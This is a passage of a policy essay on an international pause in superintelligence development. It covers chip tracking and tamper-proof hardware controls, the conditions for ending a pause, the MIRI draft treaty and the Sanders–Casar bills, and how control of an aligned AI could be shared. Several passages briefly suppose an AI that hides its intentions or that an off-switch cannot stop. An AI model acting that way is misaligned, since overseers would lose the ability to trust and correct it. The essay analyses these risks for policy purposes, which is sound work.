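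A fairer order of steps would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside control. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years and would be useful in the meantime. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail. The episode is a clear example of a commitment problem, but it is weak evidence that this problem alone would prevent a pause between two governments that both wanted one.

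A leader doesn't always strike before its advantage disappears. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. Eisenhower wondered whether the United States had a duty to start a war at the best moment, but it didn't start one. An indefinite pause would have similar running costs, because each side would have to watch the other for decades and stay ready to respond.

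The Soviet Union could build nuclear weapons later than the United States and still catch up. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, and that AI has no obvious plateau like this. If superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive advantage, a follower that refused a deal and planned to catch up might never get the chance. It would therefore have more reason to accept a pause than Stalin had to accept a deal, but the leader would also have more to give up.

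### What verification could change

Inspections can make cheating less attractive by raising the chance of catching it and by lengthening the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build a superintelligence after deciding to break the agreement.

The hardest part of catching a country that breaks the pause may be finding chips it already owns. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures data centres in H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. The cooling equipment for a site of 1,000 looks like that on the roof of a hospital or supermarket, and a site of 100 fits in a shipping container. If a government actively hid its work, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Investigators have traced 15.7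 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million to remain unaccounted for after further work.

These limits come from public research, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the task gets harder with time. If the computation needed kept falling by two-thirds each year, a project that needed 100,000 of these chips today would need about 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in four. Inspections that met the 83 percent standard when the pause began could later fall well short of it, unless the restrictions on research slowed that decline.

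New chips are much easier to track. Only three firms make the specialised memory that advanced AI chips use, and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. If governments tracked every chip from the factory, a hidden stock could not grow much. The suspicion on the first day would remain, since Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other was hiding chips.

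Breakout time depends on whether the pause leaves AI chips and the factories that make them in place. The draft treaty lets countries keep their chips in monitored buildings so that people can go on using existing AI. A government that expelled the inspectors could quickly use those chips for banned AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled the chips and factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Power would then shift slowly rather than suddenly, which Powell's argument suggests is much less likely to break a bargain, but people would lose the AI services they already have.

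Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building the agreement into AI chips. Each chip would contain a tamper-proof processor that could check what the chip was doing. In a simple version, the processor would only report this activity, and a government could stop the reports at any time. In a stricter version, it would block forbidden training and accept new rules only if all or most of the member states had signed them. A government that changed its mind could not rewrite the rules for its own chips. It would have to manufacture new ones, which would give the other members time to react.

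Such chips could also give the weaker side some leverage. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto, in which each bloc of countries could disable much of the other's AI hardware. To address fears of hidden weaknesses, each bloc could supply a processor for the same device, which would lock if the two processors disagreed. These ideas are speculative. Today's commercial security chips are not built to withstand a hostile government with years to attack them, and designers would need to create sealed casings that both sides trusted. But Soviet leaders saw foreign inspectors as a danger in themselves, which helped defeat the plans of 1946, and the proposal does address that difficulty, because a chip that proved only that it had not broken the rules would reveal far less than an inspector walking around a laboratory.

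Verification is less useful against a state that leaves openly. In the worked example, a rival with an 80 percent chance of winning would stay in the pause only if the others' response cut that chance below 58 percent or imposed an equivalent penalty. Inspectors can tell governments when to respond, but can't make those governments willing to confront a nuclear power.

A rising state could instead give away some of its new strength. Fearon points to compensation in European diplomacy, where a power that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains, so that they had less reason to attack it. A country pulling ahead in AI might share its best permitted models or put new chip factories under joint control. Aarne and Petrie think protected chips could let another state use a shared model in private, without that state being able to copy it or the owner being able to take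 it back.

Leading states would rather offer a smaller concession, such as a guarantee that their AI will not threaten anyone's nuclear deterrent. Aarne and Petrie warn that weaker states that accept this could be too far behind to catch up by the time an unforeseen weapon appears. They expect weaker states to press for a lasting balance of power early, while those states still have the military and economic strength to bargain for it.

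## Terms for ending the pause that both camps could accept

States that join a pause have to agree on the conditions for ending it before they know which camp will stop being afraid first. Good alignment research might satisfy the extinction camp while the domination camp still fears its rivals, or rivals might reach a deal that satisfies the domination camp before anyone can align a superintelligence. The agreed conditions determine whether the pause continues while one camp is still afraid.

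### Either condition, both, or a vote

Suppose that researchers show superintelligence to be safe enough that everyone puts p, the chance of misalignment, at 0.05. Suppose also that governments can agree on shared control, which prevents any side from using the AI against another, and that both camps value an aligned AI under shared control at 0.9. Development is then worth the following amounts, compared with 0.6 for a pause:

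| What people have achieved | Extinction camp | Domination camp |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Safety only | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Shared control only | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Development is better than the pause for both camps only in the last row, where it is worth 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. If either achievement alone were enough to end the pause, one camp would still face the danger it had supported the pause to prevent.

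Requiring both gives each camp a veto, but it also makes it more likely that the pause never ends. Suppose there is an even chance that researchers ever show superintelligence to be safe, and a separate even chance that governments ever agree on shared control. If both happen, either is equally likely to come first. A pause that never ends is worth 0.5, as in the earlier calculations. Leaving aside the cost of waiting, the rules are worth this much at the start:

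| Rule | Extinction camp | Domination camp |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Safety alone ends the pause | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Either condition ends it | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Only both together end it | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Both camps prefer any of these pauses to none, but they rank the three rules in opposite orders. The extinction camp likes the strictest rule least, because a pause under it has a three in four chance of never ending. Giving the domination camp a veto is therefore a concession, which the extinction camp might make only because it couldn't get a pause without the domination camp. Someone in the extinction camp who valued a permanent pause at 0.7, perhaps out of concern for later generations, would mind the strictest rule less, valuing a rule that requires both conditions at 0.74 and one that accepts either at 0.68.

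A supermajority vote, like the whaling commission's three-quarters rule, would prevent one member from holding up everyone else. But it protects a camp only if the camp is large enough to block the vote. It is also a better safeguard against extinction than against domination. Those who wanted to build could offer 75 members out of 100 a share of control and rule the other 25, whereas a misaligned AI would kill the majority too, so every member has a reason to guard against it.

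The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a theory of such rules in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is anyone whose agreement is needed to change the existing policy. Adding veto players never makes change easier, but it may not make change harder either. If Britain's views on superintelligence lay between those of the United States and China, Britain would probably accept any change that both of them wanted, so its veto would make little difference. A veto for Brazil, which might fear both superpowers, could make the pause much harder to end.

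Tsebelis was writing mainly about national lawmaking, where a legislator who loses a vote can't pass the law alone. A state that can't get a pause lifted can leave it, so extra vetoes protect fearful members only as long as the strongest members tolerate them.

### How a pause can outlast its reasons

In 2023, one critic of AI pauses used the history of nuclear power to argue that a temporary halt could become indefinite without anyone having planned it. Germany suspended its oldest reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every reactor in the country. In the United States, building a nuclear plant remained legal, but regulators kept adding requirements, and capacity has barely grown since 1990. The critic estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years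 with no fixed end date.

The critic's main reason was that nobody can prove an AI isn't hiding its intentions, so a rule requiring proof of safety might keep AI paused for decades. People who wanted to protect their jobs or disliked change could also take over a pause that others had started for safety reasons.

The historical evidence is mixed. Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and a later government extended the reactors' lives only in 2010, so the suspension gave a victory to a large existing movement. The biologists who called for a halt to some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 wanted to do that research themselves. They helped write safety rules, and the work resumed within about two years. In 2014 the United States paused funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause three years later. A moratorium on nuclear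 tests that began in 1958 ended too soon. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before a treaty banned tests above ground.

These cases suggest that a pause ends soonest when the people who asked for it want to resume the paused work. Some supporters of an AI pause, mostly in the extinction camp, would want that, but others would never have wanted superintelligence.

A long pause may still be justified. If nobody can tell whether an AI is hiding its goals, the extinction camp still has good reason to be afraid. It would be more troubling if everyone accepted that superintelligence would be safe and some members still vetoed an end to the pause, out of habit or to win more concessions.

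Governments that foresee this may refuse to join. In the earlier example, building now was worth 0.76 to a leading state with an 80 percent chance of winning. If both conditions were necessary to end the pause, that state would prefer the pause only if it thought the chance of eventually meeting both was above 72 percent. If each condition has an even chance of being met, as assumed above, the chance of meeting both is 25 percent.

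The domination camp also has reason to want a way to end the pause, since enforcement may become more intrusive over time. If the price of computing halves every two to three years, even a ban that made chips ten times as expensive would lose its effect within about a decade. The 2023 critic thought that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state, which is the kind of power the domination camp fears.

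Each member could keep a veto over ending the pause until the others offered it a set of safeguards described in the original treaty. A member that turned the safeguards down would lose its veto. Letting vetoes weaken over time could also reassure a reluctant government. For example, ending the pause might take every member's consent for ten years and three quarters of the votes after that. But the safeguards rule would be better, because a rival doesn't become less dangerous just because ten years have passed.

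### Who could end the pause under existing drafts

In the draft treaty from MIRI, Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt. Alignment researchers should have years of success behind them and agree on which methods work. Governments should have strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Leaders "may also wish" to require progress on other problems, including concentrated power.

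So dealing with domination is optional, although Scher and colleagues take it seriously. They warn that if a company built an aligned superintelligence under present conditions, between one and ten people might control it. They expect leaders to want at least several years to deal with such problems, even if researchers solve alignment quickly. The monitored project would help the domination camp somewhat, but someone who can watch a rival's AI can't necessarily stop it.

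These conditions are suggestions in the explanation that accompanies the treaty. The treaty's article on revisions lets the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, change the agreement by consensus. Other countries can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council doesn't have to adopt their proposals. Either superpower could therefore keep the pause going after the reasons for it had disappeared, and the two together could end it against the wishes of everyone else. The council can admit more members, but Scher and colleagues prefer to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly.

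The pause could also weaken without an amendment. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. But a technical body can allow larger runs for purposes that its director-general considers safe, such as medical technology. An amendment needs the support of both superpowers, whereas an exception goes ahead unless one of them vetoes it. A series of exceptions could undo the pause if neither superpower watched closely.

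The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, ten times the MIRI limit. That pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. Developers would then need the department's permission to build such models and its approval to release them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

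The temporary part has no condition about who would control the AI. According to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders wants the country's most knowledgeable scientists to develop the safety rules. That is sensible for addressing misalignment, but like the scientific consensus in the 2025 statement, it does not answer the political question of trust.

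The permanent part does more for people who fear domination, because superintelligence would stay illegal even if the department considered it safe. In Tsebelis's terms, the House, the Senate and the president would each have a veto over repeal. But when one party controls all three, they may act almost as one. People would have most reason to fear an opposing party that wanted a superintelligence for itself, and with that control it might need only enough votes to overcome a Senate filibuster.

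The line between the temporary pause and the permanent ban is also unclear. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar defines superintelligence to include systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which some current models arguably do. The House bill, as The Standard describes it, defines it more narrowly, as a system that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Under the summary's definition, the permanent ban might cover many of the systems the department would eventually approve. Even some supporters seem not to take "permanent" literally. In a statement supporting the bill, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz said that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which sounds more like an indefinite pause.

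Both versions of the bill are still in committee, the Senate's S. 5493 in Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House's H.R. 10538 in Oversight and Government Reform. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in November and that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the pause and the ban at the top of the party's agenda. But both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and President Trump could veto them.

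Another bill by Sanders, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), has a long list of release conditions. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws that required AI products to get government approval in advance, prevented AI from displacing workers and shared the industry's wealth with the public. Future data centres would not be allowed to raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, among other requirements. A law would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

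That last requirement leaves the decision to Congress, which could repeal the moratorium early without meeting any of the conditions. It could also meet all the conditions and still keep the moratorium by leaving out the sentence that ends it. The bill promises people a share of the benefits, but it doesn't limit whom an AI may obey.

### What one camp could offer the other

Once researchers have shown that superintelligence is safe, the extinction camp would gain so much from ending the pause that it could make concessions and still benefit. Shared control would lower the value of development for this camp only from about 0.90 to 0.86, because its members care little about who wins. For the domination camp, it would raise the value from 0.34 to 0.86. The domination camp would accept any shared AI that it valued at more than about 0.63, so the arrangement wouldn't have to be very good.

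The extinction camp has no superintelligence to share. Its members can help by promising to oppose any launch without safeguards, but the offer to share control has to come from the government or company that is ahead. If a leading state accepts the domination camp's numbers for everything except its own chance of winning, it would prefer shared control to a race unless that chance is above 87.5 percent. If its only alternative to racing were to continue the pause, it would prefer to race at any chance above 54 percent. A credible plan for sharing control could therefore make the pause more stable.

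A leading state could instead keep control and guarantee everyone a share of the benefits, such as income, medicine and energy. This would raise r, the value of a rival's aligned AI. With p at 0.05 and a 20 percent chance of winning, the domination camp would agree to end the pause if the guarantee raised r from 0.2 to about 0.54. The guarantee might be enough for people who mainly fear poverty or missing out on cures. It offers much less to those who object to living at someone else's mercy, because they would also depend on the ruler for the benefits.

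The third option is to limit whom the AI obeys. Developers could build it to refuse certain orders no matter who gives them, such as an order to attack another member of the treaty, or to act on important matters only when several governments approve. Either limit would address the domination camp's fear more directly than money would, but the AI would have to be trustworthy enough to enforce it.

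### Keeping the promise after launch

A fearful member can use its veto to demand better terms until the launch, but afterwards whoever controls the AI may be able to ignore that member. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem because the shift in power could be sudden and permanent.

The domination camp could still accept a fair amount of risk. Suppose that if the sharing arrangement collapsed, a rival would certainly take over with an aligned AI, an outcome the camp values at 0.2. With p at 0.05, launching would be worth more than the pause as long as the chance of collapse was below about 38 percent. For hardliners, who value a rival's rule at −0.5, the limit is about 19 percent. It is also much lower for anyone who is fairly happy with the pause, at about 8 percent for a member of the camp who values the pause at 0.8.

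A leading state could hand over money, chips or shares in its AI companies before the launch, but this would help only a little, because a state with a decisive advantage could take them back. Safeguards that nobody can easily remove would have to be part of the AI itself.

Governments break promises when their interests or leaders change, but developers who had solved alignment could give an AI lasting goals and so make it keep a promise on the governments' behalf. If the AI accepted new goals only with the consent of every member government, no single one could order it to abandon the others. All members would need to inspect its training for secret loyalties and make sure nobody was building a second AI without the same limits. A member that found a problem could still refuse to launch.

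But a joint veto over changes makes misalignment harder to correct, as does Davidson's proposed AI that refuses to help crush other countries. If switching the AI off required every member's approval, one government could leave a dangerous system running because it liked what the system was doing. The treaty could instead let any member shut the AI down but require everyone's consent to expand its powers. But once hospitals and power grids depended on the AI, any member could threaten a shutdown to get its way. And an off-switch might not work against a misaligned superintelligence.

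Governments could first practise with a shared model that is too weak for any of them to use to overpower the rest. They could run it under joint control for several years and see whether anyone tried to cheat. This would test the inspections and the voting rules, but it would be weaker evidence of how governments would behave once cheating could let one of them overpower the others.

### Agreeing on who shares control

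Bargaining over shared control could be easier than settling the original dispute because nobody has to lose completely. Two rivals who fear each other's victory can each get 0.855, and they would have the years of the pause to work out the details.

Countries would disagree about how to allocate votes, though. Votes by population would give China about four times as many as the United States, while votes by economic output would give the United States more than China. Equal votes for every country would give the two superpowers less than 2 percent of the votes between them. Each country has a reason to prefer one formula, and the winner could benefit for a very long time. Vetoes over a superintelligence could last much longer than those of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who have had theirs since 1945 and can't lose them without their own consent.

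Members could avoid some of these arguments by allowing the AI to do only what all of them approved. They would probably approve cures for most diseases and cheap clean energy, and block anything that gave one of them an advantage. A superintelligence this limited would do much less than it could, but it might still be worth 0.9 to people who mainly wanted health, wealth and safety. It would disappoint anyone who hoped it would free people under a dictatorship, because the dictator might have a veto.

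Shared control also protects only those who share it. If the United States and China ran a superintelligence together, a Brazilian might value that outcome at 0.3 and prefer to keep the pause. So might an American or Chinese dissident, because a balance between governments doesn't stop either one from using the AI against its own citizens. Winning these people over might require an AI that refuses orders a country's courts or legislature haven't approved. That would work only where those institutions were independent, and few authoritarian governments would agree to make them independent in exchange for a launch.

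Timing makes agreement even harder. States are most likely to accept fair terms early in the pause, before any is sure of being ahead. But they would then be dividing control of a technology that nobody had built, without knowing which powers mattered most. If they waited until they understood it better, they would probably also know who was ahead, and the leader would have much less reason to share.
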